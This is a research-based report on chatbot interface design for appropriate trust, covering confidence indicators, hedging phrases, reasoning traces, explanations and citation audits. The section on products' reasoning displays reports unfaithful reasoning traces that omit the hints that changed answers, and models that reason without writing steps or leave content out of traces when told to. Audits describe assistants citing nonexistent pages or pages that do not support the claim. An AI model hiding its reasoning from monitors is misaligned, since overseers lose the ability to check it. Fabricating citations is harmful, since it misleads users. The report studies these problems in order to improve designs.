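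In the experiment, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of six designs:

- no indicator
- a small label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
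- icons for the sources
- source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales, then rated their trust and overall impression again after learning whether the answer was right. The table shows the share of variation in the ratings associated with the design and with the answer's correctness, after removing variation explained by the other factors (partial eta squared).

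| Rating | Design | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy, before the reveal | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Enough information to judge accuracy, before | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Trust, before | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Overall impression, before | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Trust, after | No reliable effect | 48.5% |
| Overall impression, after | No reliable effect | 59.1% |

Before the reveal, labels produced slightly more trust than percentages (by 0.13 standard deviations), as did source icons (by 0.16). Differences this small would be hard to notice in a product.

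A good indicator should make people rate high-confidence answers as more accurate than low-confidence ones. In the experiment, the difference was only 0.15 points (3.77 versus 3.62), and even answers marked as low-confidence scored above the middle of the scale on average. The difference did not reliably depend on whether the marking was a label, a bubble, a percentage or a sentence, so the experiment gives designers no reason to prefer one format for conveying doubt.

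The effects of the design disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right, but indicators can still help before then, when people need an estimate. Trust fell by an average of 1.42 points when the answer proved wrong and rose by 0.45 when it proved right. Warren and colleagues found the sharpest falls after wrong answers marked as high confidence, and they suggest that indicators should err towards caution. Those falls may have been sharper partly because the high-confidence marking had already raised trust.

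The experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot, and participants did not have to act on an answer and could not click a source. A design that barely changes ratings could still change what people do. Kim and colleagues saw larger effects when people had to submit their own answers, though their study also used different questions and hedges.

### What "85% confident" means to users

In the interviews, people understood "confidence" in conflicting ways. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the same interview.

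These readings lead to different decisions about a drug dose marked "85% confident". Someone who sees a 15% chance that the dose is wrong has reason to look it up, but someone who thinks the system has already verified it probably won't. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because the numbers seemed more exact, but percentages can be misunderstood just as badly.

Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score represents and how the system calculated it. For a calibrated signal, the explanation could be "About 85 in every 100 answers with this score are correct. Nobody has checked this one." The second sentence addresses the most dangerous misunderstanding, that a score means someone has checked the answer. The researchers did not test whether such explanations correct people's beliefs. They interviewed eight people, all under 30, which is too few to show how common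 each belief is.

### What "likely" means to models and people

Words avoid false precision, but the same word may mean one probability in the model's answer and another to the reader. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to rate 11 expressions of probability from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the others higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people. If a model also uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than its reader does, a reader told that "side effects are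 unlikely" will underestimate the risk.

The researchers also tested whether models could convert a number into a phrase and back. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. Llama 3 8B was off by 27.7, worse than the 25 expected from always answering 50. A product that uses a small model to turn scores into hedges could therefore lose most of the information in the scores.

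In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer science questions using expressions of uncertainty, then fitted a value to each expression so that the values best predicted which answers were right. The value for "very likely" was 0.355, compared with 0.853 for people. This seems to contradict the finding that models and people broadly agree, but the study did not ask GPT-4o what the phrase meant. A model can know that people take "very likely" to mean about 85% and still attach the phrase to answers that are usually wrong.

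The exact values deserve little weight. The fitted value for "likely" was 0, compared with 0.655 for people, and "can" and "reasonable to assume" had the same value as "very likely", 0.355. These odd results may reflect too little data on each phrase. A designer could still use the method by collecting a product's answers, grouping them by hedge and counting how many in each group are correct. If only a third of the "very likely" answers are correct, the product should stop using that phrase for them, whatever number the model gives when asked to define it.

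### One answer in three forms

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the Sydney Opera House, and it replies, "Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House. Construction began in 1959, and the building opened in 1971." The building actually opened in 1973. The confidence signal gives the three claims probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60. If errors in the claims are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 56%.

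| Form | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Hedge | I'm not sure, but I think Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House. Construction began in 1959, and the building opened in 1971. |
| Percentage | Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House. Construction began in 1959, and the building opened in 1971. *56% confident* |
| Marked claim | Jørn Utzon designed the Sydney Opera House. Construction began in 1959, and **the building opened in 1971** (*uncertain: check the year*). |

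No study has compared these three versions, so predictions have to rely on other experiments. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the hedge would lead some people to search the web and fewer to accept the answer. But the hedge appears to cast doubt on the architect's name, which the model almost certainly has right, and it doesn't draw attention to the opening date. If the chatbot began many answers this way, people might also become less willing to use it.

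The percentage would probably change people's impression of the answer only slightly. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, a score for the whole answer did not reliably change agreement or accuracy, though it made people less confident in their own answers. Some readers would take 56% to mean that about half of the statements are true. The number also falls as an answer gets longer, as multiplied token probabilities do. For example, if twenty independent claims each have a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%.

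Marking the claim should lead people to check the opening date first and save them time, as U-Lens did. It is the best of the three choices here because the signal marked the claim that needed checking. If it had marked 1959 instead, the user might have confirmed that year, felt reassured and repeated 1971 without checking it. Before marking individual claims, a product team should therefore measure how many of the model's errors fall in unmarked text.

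## Decide which explanations and reasoning to display

Marking a doubtful claim draws users' attention to it, but they still have to work out whether it is right. Most chatbots already show text that might help, such as reasons for the answer or a record of the model's reasoning. Designers need to find out whether this text helps people judge an answer or only makes them more likely to accept it.

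### Justifications, traces, summaries and faithful accounts

Suppose a lawyer writes, "I think we have 30 days to appeal. Is that right?" The deadline is 21 days, but the model answers yes because the question suggested 30. Four different texts could appear with the answer.

| Text | Where it comes from | What the lawyer might read |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The model argues for its answer | "Yes. The appeal rules allow 30 days from the judgment." |
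| Reasoning trace | The model generates it before the answer | Several pages comparing rules and settling on 30 days |
| Summary of the trace | A model shortens the trace | "Compared the appeal rules and confirmed the deadline." |
| Faithful account | Software tests what changes the answer | "The model answers 21 days if the question does not mention 30." |

Software can produce the last of these by removing or replacing parts of the question and recording how the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, describes this method among several others and judges explanations by much the same three standards as Liao and Vaughan. The thesis calls an explanation plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, even if it is not faithful.

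The first three texts in the table are plausible but not faithful, because none of them mentions the suggestion that produced the answer. The justification could still be very useful. It cites a rule, so a lawyer who looks it up will find the mistake, whatever led the model to make it. Faithfulness matters more when people cannot check the answer and try to judge it by how the model reached it.

### What products show and whether it is faithful

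*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of their models' reasoning traces. DeepSeek R1 makes its full traces available.

Full reasoning traces are hard to read. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports that one small DeepSeek model averages more than 15,000 tokens on mathematics questions. The paper presents a display in which another model divides a trace into labelled phases with short summaries, and users can open any phase to read the original text. In a study, 18 people understood the reasoning more accurately and with less effort than when they read the raw trace. The paper does not claim that the trace matches the model's computation, so a user could understand the trace well and still be misled about how the model reached its answer.

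Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested for the kind of unfaithfulness in the lawyer's example. The researchers added hints to questions and found that when a hint changed the model's answer, the trace often did not mention it. Palod and colleagues also cite research that found only a loose link between the correctness of a trace and the correctness of its answer. A summary can't fix either problem because its writer has only the trace to work from.

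Traces may also be becoming less complete. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the UK AI Security Institute, concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to a Chinese news account of the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any steps that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. The account also reports that newer models were better at leaving particular content out of their traces when told to, but still found this hard in traces of tens of thousands of words. Because the models were following explicit instructions, the test does not show how often they leave things out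 in ordinary use.

OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, and that the company did not intend this (Mills, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). The trend will probably continue. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models that are better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing it down.

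A short trace is therefore not evidence that the model did little work, and a long one may omit the decisive step. A heading such as "How I worked this out" overstates what the trace shows. "Notes the model wrote before answering" would be more accurate, though nobody seems to have tested whether that heading would change how users read the notes.

### How explanations and sources affect reliance

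Most of what users see is justification, and the most detailed evidence on its effects comes from Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each, covering general knowledge, health or law, and mathematics. Participants could ask ChatGPT unlimited follow-up questions and open any sources it gave, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

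ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants accepted it in 33 of them. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they accepted it in nine. Participants then repeated the questions with suggested prompts, such as asking for sources or for reasons the answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The extra conversation therefore raised their confidence more often than it changed their answers.

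Participants paid attention to how fully ChatGPT explained an answer, whether it contradicted itself and whether it offered sources. Across both rounds, they reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant believed its answer until a source revealed the mistake.

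A sample of 16 is too small to measure these effects, so Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional model called Theta. Each of Theta's answers was right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without three links to sources. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations once. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both the right and the wrong answers. The sources came from the search engine Perplexity, and the researchers found them real, relevant and mostly accurate.

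| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed when Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Rating of the justification, right answers (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rating of the justification, wrong answers (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up, wrong answers | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |

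Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, people rated the justifications for wrong answers almost as highly as those for right ones (5.51 against 5.52), and far fewer wanted to ask follow-up questions. Sources worked better because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

People agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions must often have seemed more likely.

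Theta was also wrong half the time, and the best design depends on how accurate the model is. In the experiment, overall accuracy was highest with sources alone (52.6%), followed by sources with an explanation (51.5%), an explanation alone (47.7%) and the bare answer (44.5%). If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, showing both would give the highest accuracy, at about 74%, followed by an explanation alone (72%), sources alone (69%) and the bare answer (63%). Explanations would help in that case because they make people more likely to accept answers that are usually right. They would not help users find the 10% that are wrong, which may include the most harmful mistakes.

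Participants opened at least one source in about a quarter of the cases where sources were available, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to open sources, so some of the difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open them.

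### Flaws that readers notice and miss

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

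In Kim and colleagues' study, these contradictions occurred naturally in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of those for right answers. The comparison therefore rests on three questions, which may differ from the others in other ways. It also can't show whether a careless contradiction would make people reject a right answer. Still, the result supports checking a model's output for contradictions and pointing them out, as U-Lens does. This would take users little effort and would not require them to trust what the model says about itself.

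Readers are much better at noticing contradictions than omissions, because both halves of a contradiction are on the screen. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 800 people could spot errors in reasoning about whether a pictured situation was morally acceptable. Each person read one chain of reasoning, either intact or altered to include one kind of error, and was asked whether it contained an error.

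| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% |
| A key step left out | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Omissions were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of six models. Moral questions may be an unusually hard test because readers can object to a conclusion without finding a fault in the argument. But the pattern is a particular problem for products that show summaries. Summaries leave steps out by design, so a reader can't tell whether a missing step was absent from the trace or removed to save space.

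### When users know something the model does not

A user often has information that the model lacks. A manager may have met a job applicant, for example, while the model has only the applicant's form. In principle, showing the model's reasoning should help the manager see what the model left out. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested this with 752 people who played hiring managers.

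Participants first studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they and the AI saw the same ratings for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI could not see it. This rating had the most weight in the formula that determined the correct decisions. Participants decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

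One group saw only the words "AI is thinking" before each recommendation. Another saw a brief line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation. The researchers took the text from Gemini 2.5 Pro and streamlined it to resemble the abbreviated reasoning in commercial chatbots.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
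| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when they knew more than it did | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Everyone did better with the extra rating, but those who saw reasoning gained less from it and agreed with the AI more. The higher agreement is a bad sign because the researchers had set up the task so that people with the extra rating were more accurate than the AI. The length of the reasoning made no further difference to agreement, although in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations had raised people's confidence.

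The smaller gains may overstate the harm. Each gain is the increase in accuracy from the first 20 candidates to the last 20. Showing reasoning slightly improved accuracy on the first 20, when the AI was the better judge, so the gain would be smaller even if the final accuracy were the same. The rise in agreement is therefore clearer evidence that showing reasoning led people to follow the AI when they had good grounds to overrule it.

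The task was also artificial, with a known formula and no experienced recruiters. A doctor who has examined the patient might hold more firmly to what they found, or might be swayed by reasoning written in medical language. But the experiment casts doubt on whether it is enough to tell users what information the model lacks. The participants had been told this and had already made their own decisions, yet the reasoning still swayed them. Where users routinely have information the model lacks, a product would do better to hide the reasoning until they ask for it.

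### Five displays compared

Palod and colleagues compared most of these texts directly. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1 were correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong.

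There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer, and the others also saw the full trace, a summary of it, a justification, or arguments both for and against the answer. The researchers calculated

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
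| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

These figures don't support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that traces and justifications persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only the two-sided display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust and the fewest correct judgments. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged, so people who saw it were as accurate as those who saw both sides. Even the summary group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group.

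Palod and colleagues attribute the bare answer's poor result to participants' limited knowledge. But they assigned participants to the groups at random, so the other groups should have had the same limitation.

The more serious problem is the study's small size. Each group made about 200 judgments, so chance alone could easily produce a 10-point gap between two groups' shares of correct judgments. The largest gap in the table is 6.6 points. For wrong answers, each group made about 100 judgments, so chance could produce a 14-point gap, and the two-sided display beat the bare answer by only 7.3 points. Acceptance of right answers was about 14 points higher with traces and with justifications, which is close to the limit of what chance could produce. The true margins of error are wider than these figures because each person made eight judgments.

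Participants also said whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the justification helpful in 83.0% of cases and the trace in only 56.5%, even though the trace was the only one of these texts that R1 had generated on the way to its answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the justifications afterwards.

People accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. But they judged the answer correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). A product team that chose explanations by asking users which were helpful could therefore end up with the most persuasive ones without improving users' judgment.

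### Arguments on both sides

The evidence for two-sided explanations is weak, but the reasoning behind them is sound. A model asked to justify an answer will usually produce a convincing argument whether the answer is right or wrong, so a convincing argument is poor evidence that the answer is right. Palod and colleagues compare the two-sided display to peer review, in which a referee lists strengths and weaknesses and an editor weighs them. An argument against the answer can also suggest something specific to check. If it says "The court may have changed this deadline last year," the lawyer can look up the current deadline.

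But a model can just as easily write a plausible argument against a right answer. If users can't tell which side is stronger, they may doubt every answer equally, as they might if every answer were hedged. The group that saw both sides accepted fewer right answers than the groups that saw a trace or a justification, though these differences could be due to chance.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), also part of the thesis on varied explanations, reports a larger experiment on a related design. The 208 participants saw an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. One group saw an explanation that argued for the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. A third saw only the verdict and the system's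 certainty as a percentage.

People who saw the conflicts accepted 32.1% of wrong verdicts, compared with 39.5% for those who saw the one-sided explanation and 35.5% for those who saw neither. People who saw the conflicts also accepted slightly fewer right verdicts. None of these differences was statistically reliable, and some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

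For now, a list of objections is worth testing in products where a mistake would be serious and users have time to follow up on the objections. There is little reason to add one to every answer.

### The cost of checking

The results of these experiments seem to conflict on whether explanations help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) offers a way to reconcile such results. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. An explanation therefore reduces overreliance when it makes checking easier and being right matters enough to justify the remaining effort.

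In a simplified version of this account, an answer is worth checking if

chance that it is wrong × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose an answer has a one in 20 chance of being wrong, a mistake would waste an hour, and checking would certainly reveal the mistake. Checking is then worth up to three minutes of the user's time. A user who would have to search a document for ten minutes should accept the answer without checking. If the explanation quotes the relevant sentence and links to its place in the document, checking might take only 30 seconds, which makes it worthwhile. A fluent paragraph that restates the answer takes time to read and doesn't shorten the ten-minute search.

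Kim and colleagues paid participants the same amount whether or not they were right, and checking meant leaving the question to read an outside website, so it is not surprising that most people never opened a source. Palod and colleagues did reward correct judgments, but they chose problems that participants could not easily check, whatever the reward.

Warren and colleagues made checking much easier. They put two documents that the system had used on the same screen, and participants could open each with one click. Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three of the 208 never opened any. Overall, people accepted 73.4% of correct verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones, a far wider gap than in either of the other two experiments.

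Easy access to evidence probably explains some of that gap, but the tasks also differed. Participants chose between using the system's verdict and doing more research, and they lost nothing by choosing more research. They were also told to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Since every group could open the documents, the experiment can't isolate the effect of having them.

The study isolated the effect of the explanations. They made no reliable difference to which verdicts people accepted, but they did change how much people read. Participants opened all of the documents 83% of the time without a written explanation and 55% to 57% of the time with one. If the result holds elsewhere, a short explanation beside the evidence may save users some reading without making them worse at judging the answer.

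For the lawyer's appeal, the screen might therefore quote the sentence of the rule that sets the deadline, explain in one line how it leads to the answer, and put the reasoning trace behind a button. The quotation matters most because it can show the lawyer that the answer is wrong.

Users also need to know where a quotation comes from. Warren and colleagues deliberately removed source names from their documents, and many participants complained that they could not fully trust what they were reading. Some tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style, and several took statistics as a sign of a respectable source.

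## Provide sources that users can check

Chatbot answers contain many signs of reliability, including phrases like "according to the court" and numbered links. Designers need to know which of these signs users can check.

### From "according to" to a supporting passage

When a chatbot tells the lawyer that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, the answer could come with four kinds of support, and having one doesn't guarantee the next.

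| Support | What the lawyer finds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Language that invokes authority | "According to the court's guidance, you have 30 days." | Anything to open |
| A link | The same sentence with a link to the court's website, but the page does not exist | A real page |
| A real and relevant page | The court's guide to appeals, which covers fees and forms but gives no deadline | The claim itself |
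| A supporting passage | The sentence in the guide that sets a 30-day deadline | Proof that the guide is right |

An answer may still be wrong when a passage supports it, because support means only that the answer matches its source. After publishing the guide, for example, the court may have shortened the deadline to 21 days.

Journalists found examples of all these gaps when they evaluated assistants' answers to news questions for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Google's Gemini attributed several statements about the Los Angeles fires to CBC News, but none of its five links led to CBC. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini produced plausible links to pages that did not exist, some of them on the broadcasters' own sites. Perplexity wrote that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal",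 but the Tagesschau page it cited contains no such description. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called references like this one "ceremonial citations", because they give an impression of research without supporting the claim.

### How an answer gets its citations

Most chatbots that cite web pages use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes its answer with search results in front of it:

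1. Software turns the question into one or more searches.
2. A search engine returns pages, and the software extracts their text.
3. The software adds this text to the model's input, with a number for each page.
4. The model writes the answer and puts page numbers beside its statements, or other software adds links afterwards.

The probability of each token now depends on the retrieved text as well as the question. This makes statements from the pages more probable, but the model can still generate statements that don't come from them.

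Any of these steps can leave a claim without support. The search may return the wrong pages. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about the name "Gulf of America", including one about a mumps outbreak in 2012. The software may get only the opening paragraphs of a paywalled article. While writing, the model may fill a gap from its training, combine two pages into a conclusion that neither contains, or contradict a page. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports a Google summary that described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, although a cited page explained that the craft would loop around it without entering orbit.

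Citations can also be wrong or unclear. A model generates page numbers the same way it generates the rest of its text, so they can point to the wrong page. Software that adds links afterwards searches for pages that resemble the finished answer, so it can link to a page on the right subject that doesn't contain the claim. A single link at the end of a paragraph doesn't show which of the paragraph's statements it supports.

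### Audits of citations in 2025 and 2026

Checks on AI citations found problems from the start. In February 2025, the BBC published a study of four assistants, which the EBU study later extended to 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and found that all of them were bad at citing news.

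For the larger study, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions in 14 languages in May and June 2025. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and three other qualities. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers and significant accuracy problems in 20%. The rate of significant sourcing problems was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for both Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to verify, typically by naming a broadcaster without linking to it. None of the other assistants made such claims in more than 4% of answers.

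Gemini's result may partly reflect how the journalists worded their questions. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own content where possible, and EBU suggests that Gemini may have claimed to do so without actually doing it. The assistants have also changed since then. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had already fallen from 51% to 37% between the BBC's own two rounds of testing.

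Two audits from 2026 examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary search results. Both checked individual statements rather than rating whole answers, which gives a more precise result.

| | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | Trending searches, mostly on sport and entertainment | Realistic health questions, often long |
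| Statements checked | 98,020 | 12,175 |
| Checker | A general language model | A classifier built to verify claims |
| Unsupported | 11.0% | 52.9%, or about 43% after correction |

Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not address 7.0% of claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. The summaries averaged about 13 claims each, so a typical summary would contain one or two unsupported claims. When two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98.

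The second audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found far less support. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. People who rechecked 100 statements found support for 16 that the classifier had rejected, so the classifier was too strict. The estimate corrected for this has a wide margin of error, from about 31% to 55% unsupported.

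Agnoli and colleagues attribute the difference between the audits to their harder questions and to the different checking models. The audits also counted support differently, which probably matters too. Xu and colleagues gave their model every page that a summary cited, usually about eight, and counted a claim as supported if any of them backed it. Agnoli and colleagues looked for support in the pages cited for each statement, which is closer to what a user does when clicking the link beside a claim.

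The researchers also compared the overviews with criteria that physicians had written for each question. The share of supported statements in an overview was unrelated to its accuracy. Overviews without any sources scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, and those with sources scored 39.2%. The model may have drawn mainly on its training, or Google's system may have found the citations after writing the text, but the researchers could not tell which. Either way, users can't treat links as a sign that a health answer is right. The overviews were also least likely to include links where a mistake could do the most harm. They cited nothing for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones.

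### Citations and trust

People treat links as a good sign. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. The researchers found the citations by running each finished answer through a web search, so the model had not used them to write the answer. For some participants, the researchers replaced these citations with random links from other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number that showed the web address when participants held the mouse over it.

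Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came with the first citation, and the difference between one and five could be due to chance.

The detailed results only weakly support the abstract's claim that citations raised trust even when they were random. After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones lowered it by 0.27 from that level. Trust was therefore only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, not much more than the standard error of either estimate (0.09). The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

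People checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%) by holding the mouse over a citation. They reported less trust in the answers they checked, perhaps because doubt had led them to check. When people checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, which was not reliably different from their trust in answers with no citations. Their trust in later answers did not fall, however, so noticing an irrelevant link did not make them warier of the chatbot.

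"Checking" here meant seeing a web address, which can show that a page is about the wrong subject but not whether it supports a claim. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park ran a pilot with only six people and recorded whether they opened the source. Participants opened it for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. After opening it, they adopted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

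These figures deserve little weight. Together with the overall adoption rates, they imply that people accepted nearly every unchecked answer with an unrelated source but only about 60% of those with a matching one, although they could not have known whether the source matched. A larger study would be worthwhile, because a hedge that sends people to a source could help more than a hedge or a source alone. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source, so there is much room for improvement.

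### PaperTrail: matching claims to evidence

If people rarely look for the supporting passage, an interface could find it for them. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for researchers who ask a chatbot about scientific papers. A model extracts the claims in each paper, and other software finds the sentences that support them. When the chatbot answers a question, the model splits the answer into claims and pairs them with equivalent claims from the papers. Clicking a claim in the answer shows the matching claim and the evidence. The interface flags evidence in the answer that doesn't resemble any of the selected evidence from the papers. It also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, which an ordinary citation can't show.

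Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for another. The simpler version was already better than most chatbots, since clicking a sentence displayed the exact source passage. In each task, participants had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word draft about Mars exploration that a language model had written. They could question the chatbot about four papers as they worked. The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft people changed:

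reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ number of words in the longer version)

The count ignores common words such as "the". If someone changes 50 words in a 200-word draft without changing its length, the score is 0.75.

| | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes (d = 0.44) |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
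| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | No |

The difference in trust was moderate, at 0.44 standard deviations (d = 0.44). Participants became more sceptical of the model but edited its text no more than before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three explanations.

One explanation is that learning a complicated interface took attention away from editing. The lower usability score supports this, as do participants' complaints about clutter and lack of time. Participants also had to wait about 90 seconds for an answer to a new question. They reported the same workload with both interfaces, which counts against this explanation. It is still the best supported of the three, because waiting and finding one's way around an interface take time away from the draft even if the work feels no harder.

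Alternatively, participants may have left the text alone because they trusted PaperTrail to warn them about problems. The study has little evidence for this, since it measured trust only in the model, not in the interface.

The last explanation is that PaperTrail reassured some people and alarmed others, so the effects on their editing cancelled out. Reliance scores varied more with PaperTrail (a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.21), and the link between trust and reliance disappeared. But trust scores did not vary more, and they probably would have if people had reacted in opposite ways.

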